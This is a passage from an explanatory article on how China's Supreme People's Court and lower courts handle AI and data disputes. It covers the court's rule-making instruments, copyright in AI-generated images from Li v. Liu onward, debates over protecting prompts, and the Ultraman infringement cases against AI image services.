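# China's Supreme People's Court and its rules on AI and data property rights

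## What the Supreme People's Court announced, and how it makes rules

The Supreme People's Court (SPC) is China's highest court. It hears appeals and reopens finished cases, as top courts elsewhere do, and it also writes general rules for all lower courts. Its plans for 2026–2030 include rules on artificial intelligence and on data, two subjects on which Chinese statutes give judges little guidance. The AI disputes are about whether AI-generated images can be copyrighted, whether developers may train models on other people's work, and who is liable when a system causes harm. The gap is more basic for data, because no statute makes anyone the owner of a dataset. Government policy refers to "data property rights", meaning rights to hold data, use it and supply it to others.

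Chinese courts have decided such cases for years by applying older laws. On 27 May 2026, Liu Guixiang, a senior SPC judge, said the courts would refine their rules on both subjects over the next five years. The SPC issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes on 7 September. Rules on data have moved more slowly. On 26 November, the National Data Administration, the government agency for data policy, was only starting to invite comments on draft rules about data for AI (Gao, 2026, *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*).

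### The briefing of 27 May 2026

Liu spoke at a press briefing in Beijing on "law-based governance" held by the State Council Information Office, the central government's press office. Officials from the justice and public security ministries, the national legislature's drafting staff and a Communist Party commission also spoke. Liu is a senior member of the SPC's adjudication committee, the group of judges that approves the court's formal rules.

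According to Xinhua's *China to Refine AI-related Legal Framework* (2026), Liu said the courts would step up research and write new guidelines for emerging industries during the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national economic plan for 2026–2030. The rules would deal with new kinds of business in the digital economy, and Liu named three areas: data rights (who has a claim to data), data transactions (deals to sell or license it) and AI-generated content, such as text and images.

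Liu gave two purposes. One was to integrate digital technology more closely with the "real economy", the part that makes goods and provides services. The other was to improve China's basic institutions for data "as a factor of production". That phrase puts data beside land, labour and capital, and has been official policy since 2020, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) explains. For businesses to price, trade and invest in data as they do with other inputs, someone must be able to determine who is entitled to it, and judges do this when a deal ends in a dispute.

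The English-language reports differ in their wording. Xinhua says Liu spoke of data "rights", whereas *China advances legal reforms in public security, justice system* (Cao, 2026) uses "data ownership". Xinhua's wording is safer because Chinese courts usually speak of "data rights and interests", a lawful holder's protectable stake in data, which need not amount to ownership.

Liu did not give a draft, a date earlier than 2030, or any indication of what kind of rule the SPC had in mind, at least in these reports. Liu was more definite on other subjects. *Judicial reform supports market economy* (Cao, 2026) reports that the SPC would speed up its judicial interpretations (formal, binding rules) of the Company Law and was considering others on compensation for insider trading and market manipulation. For AI and data, Liu promised only better rules, which gave companies no guidance on whether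 they could train a model on scraped text.

### What the SPC had already disclosed

Very little of the announcement was new. On 11 March, MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026) reported remarks by Li Jian, head of the SPC's Third Civil Division, which handles intellectual property. Li said the court was drafting guiding opinions on AI disputes and would proceed cautiously, case by case, publishing representative rulings and drawing rules from them. Li and Tao Kaiyuan, an SPC vice-president, discussed the subject again at a press conference on 20 April, which Cao's *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (2026) covered.

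The SPC released a more informative document on the same day, its 22-point plan for the judicial protection of intellectual property, *人民法院知识产权司法保护实施方案（2026—2030年）* (2026). The plan is available in English in China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Implementation Plan for Judicial Protection* (2026).

In point 8 of the plan, the SPC undertakes to protect those who hold data resources, those who process and use data, and those who run data products. It wants courts to define the scope and strength of legal protection for public data, business data and personal information. It also promises better rules on who is entitled to data, on market transactions and on how the parties divide the benefits.

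Point 9 deals with AI. The SPC already has a test for AI-generated content. Judges are to look at what a person typed into the system and how that person selected and modified the results, then decide whether the output reflects the person's own original choices and expression. The SPC gives no test for the use of training data and only tells judges to handle such cases "prudently". It says it will "explore" rules on who owns AI output. It also wants judges to define accurately the legal responsibilities of developers, operators and users, but doesn't say how to divide them.

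Liu's remarks five weeks later look like a summary of these two points. They cover the same three areas, and both stated purposes appear in point 8 in nearly the same words. The May briefing is therefore better read as a public restatement of an existing work programme than as a change of course.

The programme addresses a small but growing caseload. In 2025, Chinese courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and data transactions, 25.6% more than the year before, and 915 disputes over the protection of personal information, a rise of 65%. These figures come from the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), the annual report that the court's president, Zhang Jun, delivered to the legislature on 9 March. Zhang gave no figure for AI disputes.

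Chinese courts concluded 36.2 million trial and enforcement cases that year, so data disputes were about one in 40,000. A typical local judge will never have seen one. That is a decent argument for central guidance, since such a judge has neither experience nor a statute to rely on. It is also an argument for going slowly, because 908 cases spread over many questions leave only a handful of rulings on each.

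### How Party and state plans set the agenda

The SPC takes these subjects partly from national policy. Its notice on the September guidance, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), traces the work to the 15th Five-Year Plan. The plan's outline provides for "exploring" rules on who owns what AI generates and on how to divide responsibility among developers, operators and users. Point 9 of the April plan repeats both items.

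A second channel is the national intellectual property plan, which a joint conference of ministries and other central bodies issues each year. Item 19 of the 2026 plan assigns the SPC and five other bodies to work out protection rules for big data, AI and blockchain. The 2025 plan had almost the same sentence. Susan Finder, a scholar of the SPC, quotes both in *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* (2026) on her blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor. She explains that the SPC negotiates these targets with the other bodies and then has to meet them. On 31 July, the State Council, China's cabinet, added its own five-year plan, which calls for better rules on AI-generated works and for work on rules about data as intellectual property, according to An's *China to Enhance IP Protection Rules on AI by 2030* (2026).

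The Party ranks above the ministries. In 2025 its Central Committee issued opinions on strengthening the work of the courts, which Zhang Jun has called a major political task for them. Party leaders, including Xi Jinping, also commented on a draft of the SPC's annual report before Zhang delivered it, according to Zhu and Finder's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* (2026).

Outsiders can fairly easily predict which subjects the SPC will choose, because the planning documents list them, sometimes a year or more ahead. The content of the rules is much harder to predict. If a planning document mentions exploring rules on the ownership of AI output, the eventual rules could give ownership to the user, the developer or nobody.

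### The kinds of rule and their force

By "rules", Liu could have meant several different things. The strongest type is the judicial interpretation, a formal SPC rule on how to apply a law. It binds every court, and judges may cite it as the basis for a judgment, so in practice it works much like legislation. The SPC drafts interpretations slowly and intends them to last for years, which is why, according to Finder, it did not use one for AI disputes.

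The SPC used a judicial policy document instead. These documents, often titled "Opinions", guide how courts apply existing law, but they are neither law nor an interpretation of it. A judge who follows one must still base the judgment on a statute or an interpretation. Although the documents are not binding, lower-court judges have good reason to follow them. The SPC sits at the top of the appeal system and supervises the courts below it, so a judge who ignores its stated view risks being reversed.

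The SPC also makes rules through decided cases. It selects, edits and numbers certain cases as "guiding cases", with the approval of its adjudication committee. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases* cites former SPC judge Guo Feng's view that guiding cases are "de facto binding". A court hearing a dispute that resembles a guiding case in its basic facts and applicable law should refer to that case's "main points of adjudication", a short statement of the rule that the SPC prints with the case. The SPC issued its first guiding cases on data rights, a set of six, in August 2025, according to CMS's *China's Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights*.

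Reference cases come next. The SPC reviews them and puts them in the People's Court Case Database, which it opened in 2024 and which held more than 5,300 cases, including guiding cases, by March 2026. Typical cases are even less formal. Courts publish them in batches as examples to guide judges, signal policy and educate the public, and Finder notes that they have no authoritative definition. Lawyers can use a typical case to see which position the SPC favors, but judges in later cases don't have to follow it.

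In point 16 of its April plan, the Supreme People's Court ranked the main sources for deciding intellectual property disputes. Laws, administrative regulations and judicial interpretations come first. Judges are to follow guiding cases and consult the other cases in the database. The list does not include policy documents such as the September Opinions, even though news reports may describe the Opinions as China's new AI law.

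In 2025 the SPC issued 15 judicial interpretations, 20 guiding cases and 641 typical cases. Zhang Jun has said he prefers cases because interpretations and policy documents "take a relatively long time to formulate", while a well-chosen judgment can be issued quickly and is easier to understand. In March, Li Jian similarly spoke about distilling rules from individual rulings.

A rule can also move from one type of document to another. Finder describes how points from typical cases reappear in the minutes of judicial conferences, and how rules from guiding cases or interpretations end up in statutes. One interpretation of December 2025 drew on questions that judges had put to the Court Answers Platform, an online service where higher courts give lower ones non-binding answers. A first-instance judgment on AI may therefore contain an early version of a rule in national law, or it may have no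 effect on later rules.

Many of those first-instance judgments come from China's three internet courts, in Hangzhou (since 2017), Beijing and Guangzhou (both since 2018). These courts try disputes that arise online, such as those over e-commerce, online copyright and harm done on the internet, and they conduct most of the procedure online too. They hear many early cases about new technology, including *Li v. Liu*, the 2023 case on copyright in an AI-generated picture, which the Beijing court decided. But they are trial courts, so their judgments bind only the parties unless a higher court or the SPC takes up the reasoning.

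### The laws that judges already have

At the May briefing the vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, said that the ministry would speed up comprehensive legislation to support the healthy development of AI, but he gave no date for a bill. MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) presented this and Liu's remarks as parts of one effort. In its notice of 7 September the Supreme People's Court said that China still had no dedicated AI law, so the court had worked from existing statutes such as the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Regulators have had rules in force since 2023 for companies that offer generative AI to the public, but these mainly set the companies' duties towards the state and the public, and leave most questions between private parties to the general law.

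Article 127 of the Civil Code defers to any other laws that protect data and creates no right of its own. Someone who sues over data or an AI system therefore has to base the claim on one of five older bodies of law.

Copyright protects original expression, which can include an original selection or arrangement of data but not the underlying facts. Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information that is not publicly known and that its holder has taken steps to keep confidential. Unfair competition law forbids businesses to compete dishonestly. Contract law enforces agreements, but only between the parties to them. Tort law holds people liable for wrongfully harming others, including harm to their reputation, privacy or rights in their own voice and likeness.

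Most of these offer little help in a common kind of data dispute. Suppose a company collects millions of shop reviews on its website and a competitor copies them with a scraping program. The reviews are public, so they are not secret. The company did not write them and has probably arranged them in an obvious way, such as by date or rating, so its copyright claim is weak. The competitor may never have agreed to the website's terms, so a contract claim may fail too. That leaves unfair competition law, where for most of the past decade the company would have had to rely on the general clause.

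The general clause is Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. It requires businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics, and it defines unfair competition broadly, as conduct that breaks the law, disrupts the competitive order and harms other businesses or consumers. The rest of the law lists specific wrongs such as passing off, false advertising and commercial bribery. In a 2022 judicial interpretation, the SPC allowed courts to apply Article 2 to conduct that disrupts competition and causes harm but is not covered by that list or by the patent, trade mark and copyright statutes.

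The clause is attractive to judges in data cases because it lets them ask whether the defendant took the data dishonestly, without deciding who owns it or relying on a theory of data as property. In its work report, the Supreme People's Court mentions a Jiangsu case in which the court found that stealing a data collection to build a data product was unfair competition, and awarded 30 million yuan, including punitive damages.

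"Business ethics" is a vague standard, so a business cannot easily tell in advance how a judge will view a new kind of scraping, and a buyer of data cannot tell how much protection comes with the purchase. The clause can also shield an established company from a newcomer that has merely found a better use for the same information. The SPC evidently worries about this, since it told courts in point 7 of the April plan to apply the law's general and catch-all provisions prudently and not to restrict competition too much.

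The legislature narrowed the gap a little in 2025, when it revised the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The revision specifically bans improper means, such as fraud or getting around technical protections, of obtaining or using data that another business lawfully holds. If a competitor takes data without such means, the judge may still have to rely on Article 2, which judges are now instructed to use sparingly.

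## Copyright in AI-generated images: Li v. Liu and the rulings after it

Chinese copyright law protects original works by human authors, so when someone uses an image generator, a judge has to decide whether their prompts and choices make them an author. An earlier case concerned text. In 2018 Tencent staff used the company's Dreamwriter software to produce a stock-market article, another company copied it, and Tencent sued and won, as Mondaq's *AI Generated Content Chinese Courts Shifting Views on Copyright* recounts. The starting point for images is the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), which gave the user copyright. Courts have since ruled both ways, mostly depending on what the person claiming authorship could prove.

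### How Li made the picture

In February 2023 Li used Stable Diffusion, an open-source model that turns text into pictures, to make a photographic close-up of a young woman at dusk. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image that fits the text appears. Li later repeated the process on video for the court, so the judgment contains an unusually exact account of it.

Li first chose two model files that other people had shared online. One set the general look, and the other was a small add-on whose influence Li could adjust. Li then entered prompts, or written descriptions of the picture, asking for an ultra-realistic colour photo of a "Japan idol" with dreamy black eyes and reddish-brown plaits, outdoors, in the golden light before sunset, with the grain of old film.

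Negative prompts specify what the model should avoid. Li's list had more than a hundred terms, many of them repeated. Li wrote only the first eight, which ruled out paintings, cartoons and computer graphics, and copied the rest, including missing fingers, from a forum post.

Li entered the numerical settings last. Li set the model to 33 steps, the image height to 768, and the guidance scale, which controls how closely the model follows the text, to 9. Li also entered a seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. After the model produced a first picture, Li made three changes in turn, each producing a new picture. Li reduced the add-on's weight to 0.75, then lowered the seed by one, then added descriptions such as "shy" and "cool pose" and general terms for quality such as "masterpiece". The dispute concerned the fourth picture.

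Li posted it on the social media platform Xiaohongshu on 26 February, tagged as an AI illustration. Four days later Liu, a blogger with 46,000 followers, used it to illustrate a love poem. Xiaohongshu adds a watermark with the user's number to downloaded pictures, but Liu's copy lacked it. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan, claiming infringement of the rights to be named as author and to make a work available online.

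Li argued that every stage had involved choice. Li had chosen from tens of thousands of free models, and the prompts followed a plan covering the type of art, subject, setting, composition and style. Li had also learned by experiment how the model's settings affected the image, for instance that a square picture tends to give a close-up and a 1:2 ratio may produce two people.

Liu's defence hardly mentioned AI. As the judges recorded it, the defence did not argue that AI output cannot be a copyright work, although the ruling against Liu is China's leading one on that question. Liu said that the picture came from a web search, could no longer say where it had been found, and was not sure that Liu's opponent, Li, had any rights in it. Liu also argued that the poem was the main content and that it earned no money, and claimed to be seriously ill and unable to pay. To show how cheap such pictures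 were, Liu submitted screenshots, including an offer of more than 12,000 for 9.90 yuan.

### The court's tests

Article 3 of the Copyright Law defines a work as an intellectual achievement in literature, art or science that is original and takes a certain form. The judges split this definition into four requirements and addressed two of them in one sentence. They reasoned that the picture looked like any other photograph or painting, so it belonged to the field of art and had a form.

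The court took "intellectual achievement" to mean that the work must reflect intellectual input from a natural person. It found that Stable Diffusion draws the lines and adds the colours in a person's place, giving that person's idea a visible form, rather than retrieving a finished picture as a search engine would or rearranging elements that its designers prepared. Li had decided how the figure should appear, picked and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and chosen which result to keep, and the court held that this input met the requirement.

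Originality was a harder question. The judges required independent creation and an expression personal to the author, which excludes "mechanical" achievements, where anyone who follows the same formula gets the same result. They refused to set a general rule for AI pictures, but said as a guide that a picture is more personal the more the user's request differs from other people's and the more precisely that request describes the elements and composition.

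The judges accepted that the model had basically "drawn" the lines and colours and that Li had not told it exactly how. But they found Li's personal expression in designing the figure through prompts, arranging the layout through settings, and adjusting the image over several rounds. zgm.cn quotes the presiding judge, Zhu Ge, as saying that people no longer need to draw by hand but may still select and arrange what appears.

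At the hearing, Li changed single prompts or settings, and the software produced different pictures. The judges concluded that other users would get other results, so the picture was not mechanical. This is the weakest step in the ruling, because lowering the seed by one also gives a different picture and takes no taste or judgment. The demonstration proved that the inputs mattered, but not that the differences came from Li's artistic decisions. In their findings of fact, the judges also noted that Li had copied most of the negative prompts, but they did not mention it again.

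The court then classified the picture as a work of fine art, a category that covers flat or three-dimensional works of aesthetic value made with lines and colours. It therefore did not need the statute's catch-all category, which Li had pleaded as a fallback.

The court then considered who the author was. Under the statute, an author is a natural person, a legal person such as a company, or an unincorporated organisation, so the model could not qualify. Its designers did not qualify either, because they had put their intellectual effort into a tool, had no intention of making this picture, took no part in generating it, and disclaimed any right to the output in their licence. The court therefore treated Li as the author.

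The judges also distinguished Li from a client who commissions a painting, although their positions look much alike. The painter is normally the author, even if the client describes the painting in detail. The judges reasoned that a painter has a will and puts personal judgment into the painting, whereas a model has no free will or legal personality. They concluded that Li was the only possible author and had used the model as a tool, as photographers do with increasingly automatic cameras.

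That settles who the author is when two people could be, but not whether the picture must have an author at all. If it had none, anyone could use it freely. The judges rejected that outcome mainly on policy grounds, saying that copyright exists to encourage creation and should encourage people to create with the newest tools.

Liu lost on both claims. Since Liu could not explain where the picture came from or what had happened to the watermark, the court inferred that Liu had removed the watermark. It ordered Liu to post an apology for at least 24 hours and to pay 500 yuan, which was a tenth of what Li had sought and the statutory minimum. The court added that good faith required Li to disclose the use of AI, which Li had done with the "AI illustration" tag.

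Neither side appealed, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning. The Beijing Internet Court put the ruling first in its collection of typical cases, *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025). The SPC had not adopted it as a typical case, according to National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### Hearts, chairs and a cat pendant

The next well-known ruling also favoured the user. Lin had generated a picture with the image generator Midjourney and refined it in Photoshop. The picture showed half a heart standing on water in front of a city, with its reflection completing the shape. Two companies posted close copies. In March 2025, the court in Changshu, Jiangsu province, announced that it had upheld Lin's copyright, according to *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).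 Lin had an easier case than Li because someone who reworks a picture in Photoshop directly decides how parts of it look.

Twelve days after that announcement, a court in Zhangjiagang, in the same province, refused protection. China Law Insight calls the case *Feng v. Dongshan Company* and describes it as the first in which a Chinese court denied copyright in AI-generated pictures. Feng, a designer, had used Midjourney to create pictures of transparent, butterfly-shaped children's chairs, and posted them on Xiaohongshu in August 2023, hoping to find a manufacturer. The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright"… First Ruling in China* reports that the series had 17 images.

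Feng had also posted the prompts. A potential partner contacted Feng, but the talks failed, and the defendants entered similar prompts into Midjourney, modified the results over several rounds, and made and sold butterfly chairs. Feng sued over three of the pictures and asked for 200,000 yuan. The claim failed, and *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) gives the fullest account of why.

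The judges distinguished between a picture that a person creates with AI's help and one that the AI mainly generates itself. To prove the former, a claimant needed clear records of the creative process, including distinctive choices and changes to the initial output, such as refined prompts or adjusted settings. Feng had no adequate records. When Feng tried to regenerate the pictures from almost the same prompts, the chairs came out noticeably different, and Feng acknowledged that the software's results were random. The judges took this as evidence that Feng had not determined how the chairs looked.

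The judges also refused to protect the prompts. In *Information Technology 2026*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) summarise the ruling as holding that copyright covers only concrete original expression and that prompts merely state abstract ideas.

Reports conflict on whether Feng appealed. DLA Piper lawyers write in Technology's Legal Edge that Feng appealed to the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court and lost, while The Asia Business Daily says nobody appealed. The ruling is final either way, but it would carry more weight if an intermediate court had upheld it.

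The Beijing Internet Court, which had decided *Li v. Liu*, later also rejected a claim to copyright in an AI-generated image. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* describes the case, which the court announced in September 2025. Zhou had posted a picture of a crystal cat pendant in a WeChat group while working with a technology company, and the company later used the picture in promotions. The company argued that it and Zhou had chosen the material and prompts together, and that Zhou could not prove otherwise.

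Zhou had kept no record of the original generation and offered a re-creation made during the lawsuit. The court found that Zhou had used the software's description function to produce text from the finished picture. That text described the picture but could not show which instructions had produced it. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works* reports that the court also found the re-creation neither consistent nor comparable with the original process. Zhou lost both at trial and on appeal.

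Li's video was also a re-creation, so the court cannot have meant that later reconstructions never count as evidence. Li had the original prompts, settings and seed, and could run them again to reproduce the disputed picture. In addition, Liu did not claim to have helped make it.

Judge Wang Yanjie, commenting on the pendant ruling, said that whoever claims originality must prove it, as with any other work. But generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so judges have to look more closely at each case. Wang listed prompts, successive versions, sketches, and records of selection and modification as useful evidence, and advised creators to keep them from the start. The advice is sensible, but the rule puts illustrators who admit to using AI at a disadvantage. They must produce such records, while an illustrator who passes the same picture off as hand-drawn may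 never have to unless the other side becomes suspicious.

### Prompts as works, and a drama in Wuhan

One company tried to avoid the problem by claiming copyright in its prompts instead of its pictures. In 2022 it had entered six sets of English prompts into Midjourney, asking for jellyfish, koi, mushrooms and other natural subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha. It later found near-identical pictures on the defendants' Xiaohongshu account, and also found a Midjourney account that had used the same prompts. It argued that the prompts were literary works, comparable to screenplays.

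The Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai dismissed the claim on 6 November 2025. According to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026), the court found that the prompts were unordered lists of common artistic terms, with no grammar or narrative to make them original, and that they conveyed ideas, which copyright does not protect. It also found that even if the prompts had been works, the company had not proved that the defendants controlled the other Midjourney account. The judges also worried that copyright in short strings of keywords would restrict the free use of language and hold back AI innovation.

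According to the Korean lawyer Jung Ho-sun, in *공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가* (2026), the court said that a prompt might still qualify for copyright if it had a narrative structure, an unusual arrangement of language or a high degree of creative editing. The Shanghai High People's Court later included the ruling in a batch of typical cases, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*. This gives the ruling some influence in the city. It should not count as a refusal to protect AI pictures, since the company never claimed copyright in them.

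In the most recent ruling, the Jiang'an District People's Court in Wuhan held a company liable for copying a 47-episode short drama that another company had made with the help of AI tools. The drama ran about an hour in all. One day after its release, the copier's video channel posted the whole series under a new title with advertisements added. 经视直播's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026) calls this Hubei province's first copyright case over an AI short drama. The report appeared on 29 September 2026, three weeks after the SPC had declined to say whether AI output can be a copyright work. Trial courts evidently do not regard the SPC's position as a reason to stop protecting AI output.

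### One standard or several

The DLA Piper lawyers argue that the Beijing, Changshu and Zhangjiagang courts all applied the same principle, that the finished picture must contain enough original human input. Li and Lin refined their pictures over several rounds, while Feng claimed copyright in the first output from a single set of prompts. But Zhang and colleagues, at another firm, wrote in 2026 that a fully consistent approach had yet to emerge.

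DLA Piper's explanation fits both the wording of the rulings and the pendant case, where the same court applied its earlier test to a claimant with no usable evidence. It fits less well with how the judges treated randomness. The judges in Beijing counted it in Li's favour that changing an input changed the picture, while those in Zhangjiagang counted it against Feng that nearly the same input gave different pictures.

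Each inference is reasonable on its own, but both programs can either reproduce an image or generate a new one from the same prompt. Stable Diffusion would have generated a different woman if Li had used the same prompt with a new seed. Li could reproduce the original because Stable Diffusion lets users fix the seed, whereas Midjourney picks a random one unless the user specifies it. So a software setting that has little to do with creativity may partly explain why one claimant won and another lost.

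The view that prompts are only ideas is harder to reconcile with the rulings. If that view is right, a user who only writes prompts contributes nothing that copyright protects, and Li had done little else. The rulings are still compatible if a long series of prompts, settings and selections can leave a personal mark on a picture, even though no single prompt would qualify as a text. But a court that takes this position should ask how much of the picture those choices determined, and the Beijing judges barely addressed that question.

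The courts seem to apply the same standard without having agreed on the threshold for meeting it. Any of them would probably protect Lin's picture, and none would protect Zhou's. Li's is doubtful because he made only three adjustments, one of them to the seed, and did not edit the image afterwards. The test in the SPC's April 2026 plan is based on what a person typed, selected and modified, which is close to the Beijing court's approach and favours people in Li's position.

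### The arguments for and against protection

The SPC did not include that test in its September Opinions. Zhou Jiahai, head of the SPC's research office, and other drafters explained why in a commentary published the same day. An Ranran describes the commentary in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026). The drafters say a work must have a human creator, be original, and have some form of expression. They found that scholars and judges were far from agreeing on whether AI output can meet these requirements, and said that no country had yet set a precedent for regulating the question.

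The point about precedent is true only in a narrow sense. Britain created a category of "computer-generated works" in 1988, as the law scholar Zhang Jinping notes in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护* (2025), although software then followed rules written by people. The US Copyright Office stated in guidance issued in 2023 and 2025 that prompts alone do not justify protection. The disagreement among Chinese lawyers is the better reason for waiting.

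Supporters of protection start from the claim that AI is a tool. Li Yang and Xing Hetong, of the China University of Political Science and Law, defend this claim in *论人工智能生成内容在著作权法中的定性* (2024). They argue that the user shows originality in choosing and arranging prompts, and that randomness in the output does not negate it. They would judge an AI picture as courts judge a photograph, by looking at the final image, and use the prompts only as supporting evidence. Under this approach, Zhou's missing records would have mattered much less.

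Zhang Jinping accepts that AI output can qualify for copyright but thinks the camera comparison fails, because a camera mechanically records a scene the photographer has already visualised, whereas a generator converts the user's idea into an image "autonomously". Zhang would therefore require a visualised idea, enough control for that idea to be an effective cause of the final image, and a record to prove it. Wan Yong and Li Yalan, of Renmin University, go further in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (2026), which deals with output produced by instructions alone. They argue that the machine weakens the causal link between the person's actions and the output, and that even a long, elaborate prompt does not prove a stable link or originality.

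*论人工智能生成内容的可版权性标准* (2024) gives the best reply to critics who require AI users to completely control or foresee a work's expression. No author does this, so ordinary art would fail the same standard. The article also argues that these critics confuse an author's intention to make a certain kind of work with the intention to convey a particular meaning. This rules out complete control as a test, but it doesn't show that any degree of control is enough. Someone who types one line and accepts the first result decides much less than a painter who lets watercolour run, because the painter still chooses where to put the brush and when to stop.

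The two sides also disagree about incentives. The Beijing judges expected protection to encourage people to create with new tools. Wan Yong and Li Yalan reply that copyright need only let the AI industry operate normally, and that an extra reward for AI output would discourage individuals who create by traditional means. Liu's screenshots support their view because they show 12,000 pictures on offer for less than ten yuan, so the market already has plenty of supply. The incentive argument is stronger for works like the Wuhan drama, because a company spends money on a long production and a competitor can take its audience within a day.

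Cao Bo, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, acknowledges in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径* (2026) that Chinese courts lean towards protection, but argues that protection would distort incentives to produce knowledge and shrink the stock of material that anyone may freely use. Li Yang and Xing Hetong dismiss the related fear of an "anticommons", in which so many people own rights that nobody can use anything. The 2024 article on copyrightability likewise argues that there would be no flood of claims, because each right would be very narrow.

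A narrow right helps someone who independently generates a similar picture, but not a blogger like Liu, who finds an image online and cannot tell whether a person did enough work on it to own it. Li Yang and Xing Hetong also predict that AI output will never seriously threaten human art because it lacks authenticity, but whether it does depends on public taste, which no court can settle.

Cao proposes a compromise in which people who select and arrange AI output into an original compilation would get copyright in the compilation, but others could use the compilation without permission if they paid a fee. The people whose knowledge goes into training language models would also receive compensation. Courts could protect the compilations under existing law, but the paid licence and the compensation would need legislation.

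## Infringing output and training on others' works: the Ultraman cases

When an AI-generated picture copies a famous character, the character's owner can object to the picture itself and to the developer's use of the owner's pictures to train the model. Chinese courts have ruled mostly on the first objection. Their leading cases concern Ultraman, a giant superhero from Japanese television whose copyright belongs to Tsuburaya Productions.

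Tsuburaya's exclusive licensee in China is a Shanghai company known in English as SCLA. In early 2024 it sued two AI services, one in Guangzhou and one in Hangzhou, and won both cases. The Guangzhou court held that the service itself had copied Ultraman, while the Hangzhou courts held that the service had helped its users infringe.

### The image generator in Guangzhou

The Guangzhou defendant ran a website called Tab, which offered a chatbot and an image generator. To generate images, Tab sent each prompt to another company's model through a programming interface and showed the user the resulting picture.

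King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* reports that in late December 2023 SCLA found that the prompt "Ultraman" produced a picture identical to one of the originals. "Ultraman with long hair" produced the same figure with long hair, and a request for a cartoon style produced a cartoon Ultraman.

The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on 8 February 2024. It presumed that the defendant had had access to the originals, because Ultraman is famous in China, anyone can watch the series on streaming sites such as iQiyi, and the defendant offered no evidence to the contrary. It found the pictures substantially similar to the originals and held that they infringed the right of reproduction. It also held that some pictures infringed the right of adaptation, because they kept part of the original design and added new features. SCLA had also relied on the right to make works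 available online, but the court did not rule on that separately because the claim concerned the same conduct.

SCLA therefore won without proving that anyone had trained the model on Ultraman. Jiang and Wu (2024), in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, write that the court shifted the burden of proof on causation to the defendant, which spared SCLA a difficulty that claimants face in Europe and America. They attribute this shift to the court's focus on the duty of care. The presumption of access probably helped SCLA at least as much, but it would help the owner of an obscure work much less.

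The court considered fault in deciding damages. It measured the defendant's conduct against the 2023 rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. The defendant said these did not apply to a company that merely connected to someone else's model, but the rules expressly cover services offered through a programming interface. The court found that Tab had no channel for complaints, did not warn users against infringing other people's rights, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. It awarded SCLA 10,000 yuan.

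The third failure, the lack of labels, has little to do with SCLA's loss. The court reasoned that labels protect both copyright owners and the public, but a labelled copy of Ultraman can replace a licensed picture just as well as an unlabelled one.

The order to stop infringing probably burdened the defendant more than the damages did. Tab had begun to filter some keywords, but at trial other Ultraman-related prompts still produced the character. The court told the defendant to take further measures until such prompts no longer produced substantially similar pictures. According to HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies*, the defendant also had to let users keep using the prompt words normally, so it could not just ban them. A company that only rents access to a model can screen prompts and check finished pictures, but it cannot retrain the model so that it no longer produces Ultraman.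 However, the court said it wanted to avoid overburdening providers at an early stage of the industry.

SCLA also asked the court to order the defendant to delete Ultraman from the training data. The court refused because the defendant had not trained the model.

### The add-on models in Hangzhou

SCLA filed its Hangzhou suit on 20 February 2024, twelve days after the Guangzhou judgment. The defendant, Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, ran a platform that Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI-Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China* calls Tentacle AI, a literal translation of its Chinese name. Users could generate pictures on the platform, and train and share small add-on models called LoRAs.

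LoRA stands for "low-rank adaptation". An image model consists mainly of large tables of numbers, which training adjusts. Adjusting all of them to teach the model one character takes a lot of computing power. LoRA training leaves the original tables unchanged and produces a correction to add to them. The correction for each table is stored as two narrow tables, which multiply together to give one the size of the original. For a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the two narrow tables might hold 8,000 numbers each, so the user trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. An ordinary user can make a LoRA from a modest set of pictures and share it as a small file. Li used a LoRA for the portrait in *Li v. Liu*.

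On Tentacle AI, users uploaded Ultraman pictures, chose a base model, adjusted some settings and published the resulting LoRA. Other users loaded it on top of the base model, typed a prompt and got close copies of Ultraman. The platform displayed the pictures and LoRAs on its homepage, under "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

SCLA claimed unfair competition and infringement of the right to make works available online. It asked for 300,000 yuan, the deletion of all related models, pictures and data, and a block on the character's name across the platform. According to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, the defendant said that it offered neutral tools with many lawful uses, that users had supplied all the Ultraman pictures, and that it had a takedown procedure. It relied on the "safe harbour", a rule that protects hosts from liability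 for users' uploads if they remove infringing material when notified and had no earlier reason to know about it.

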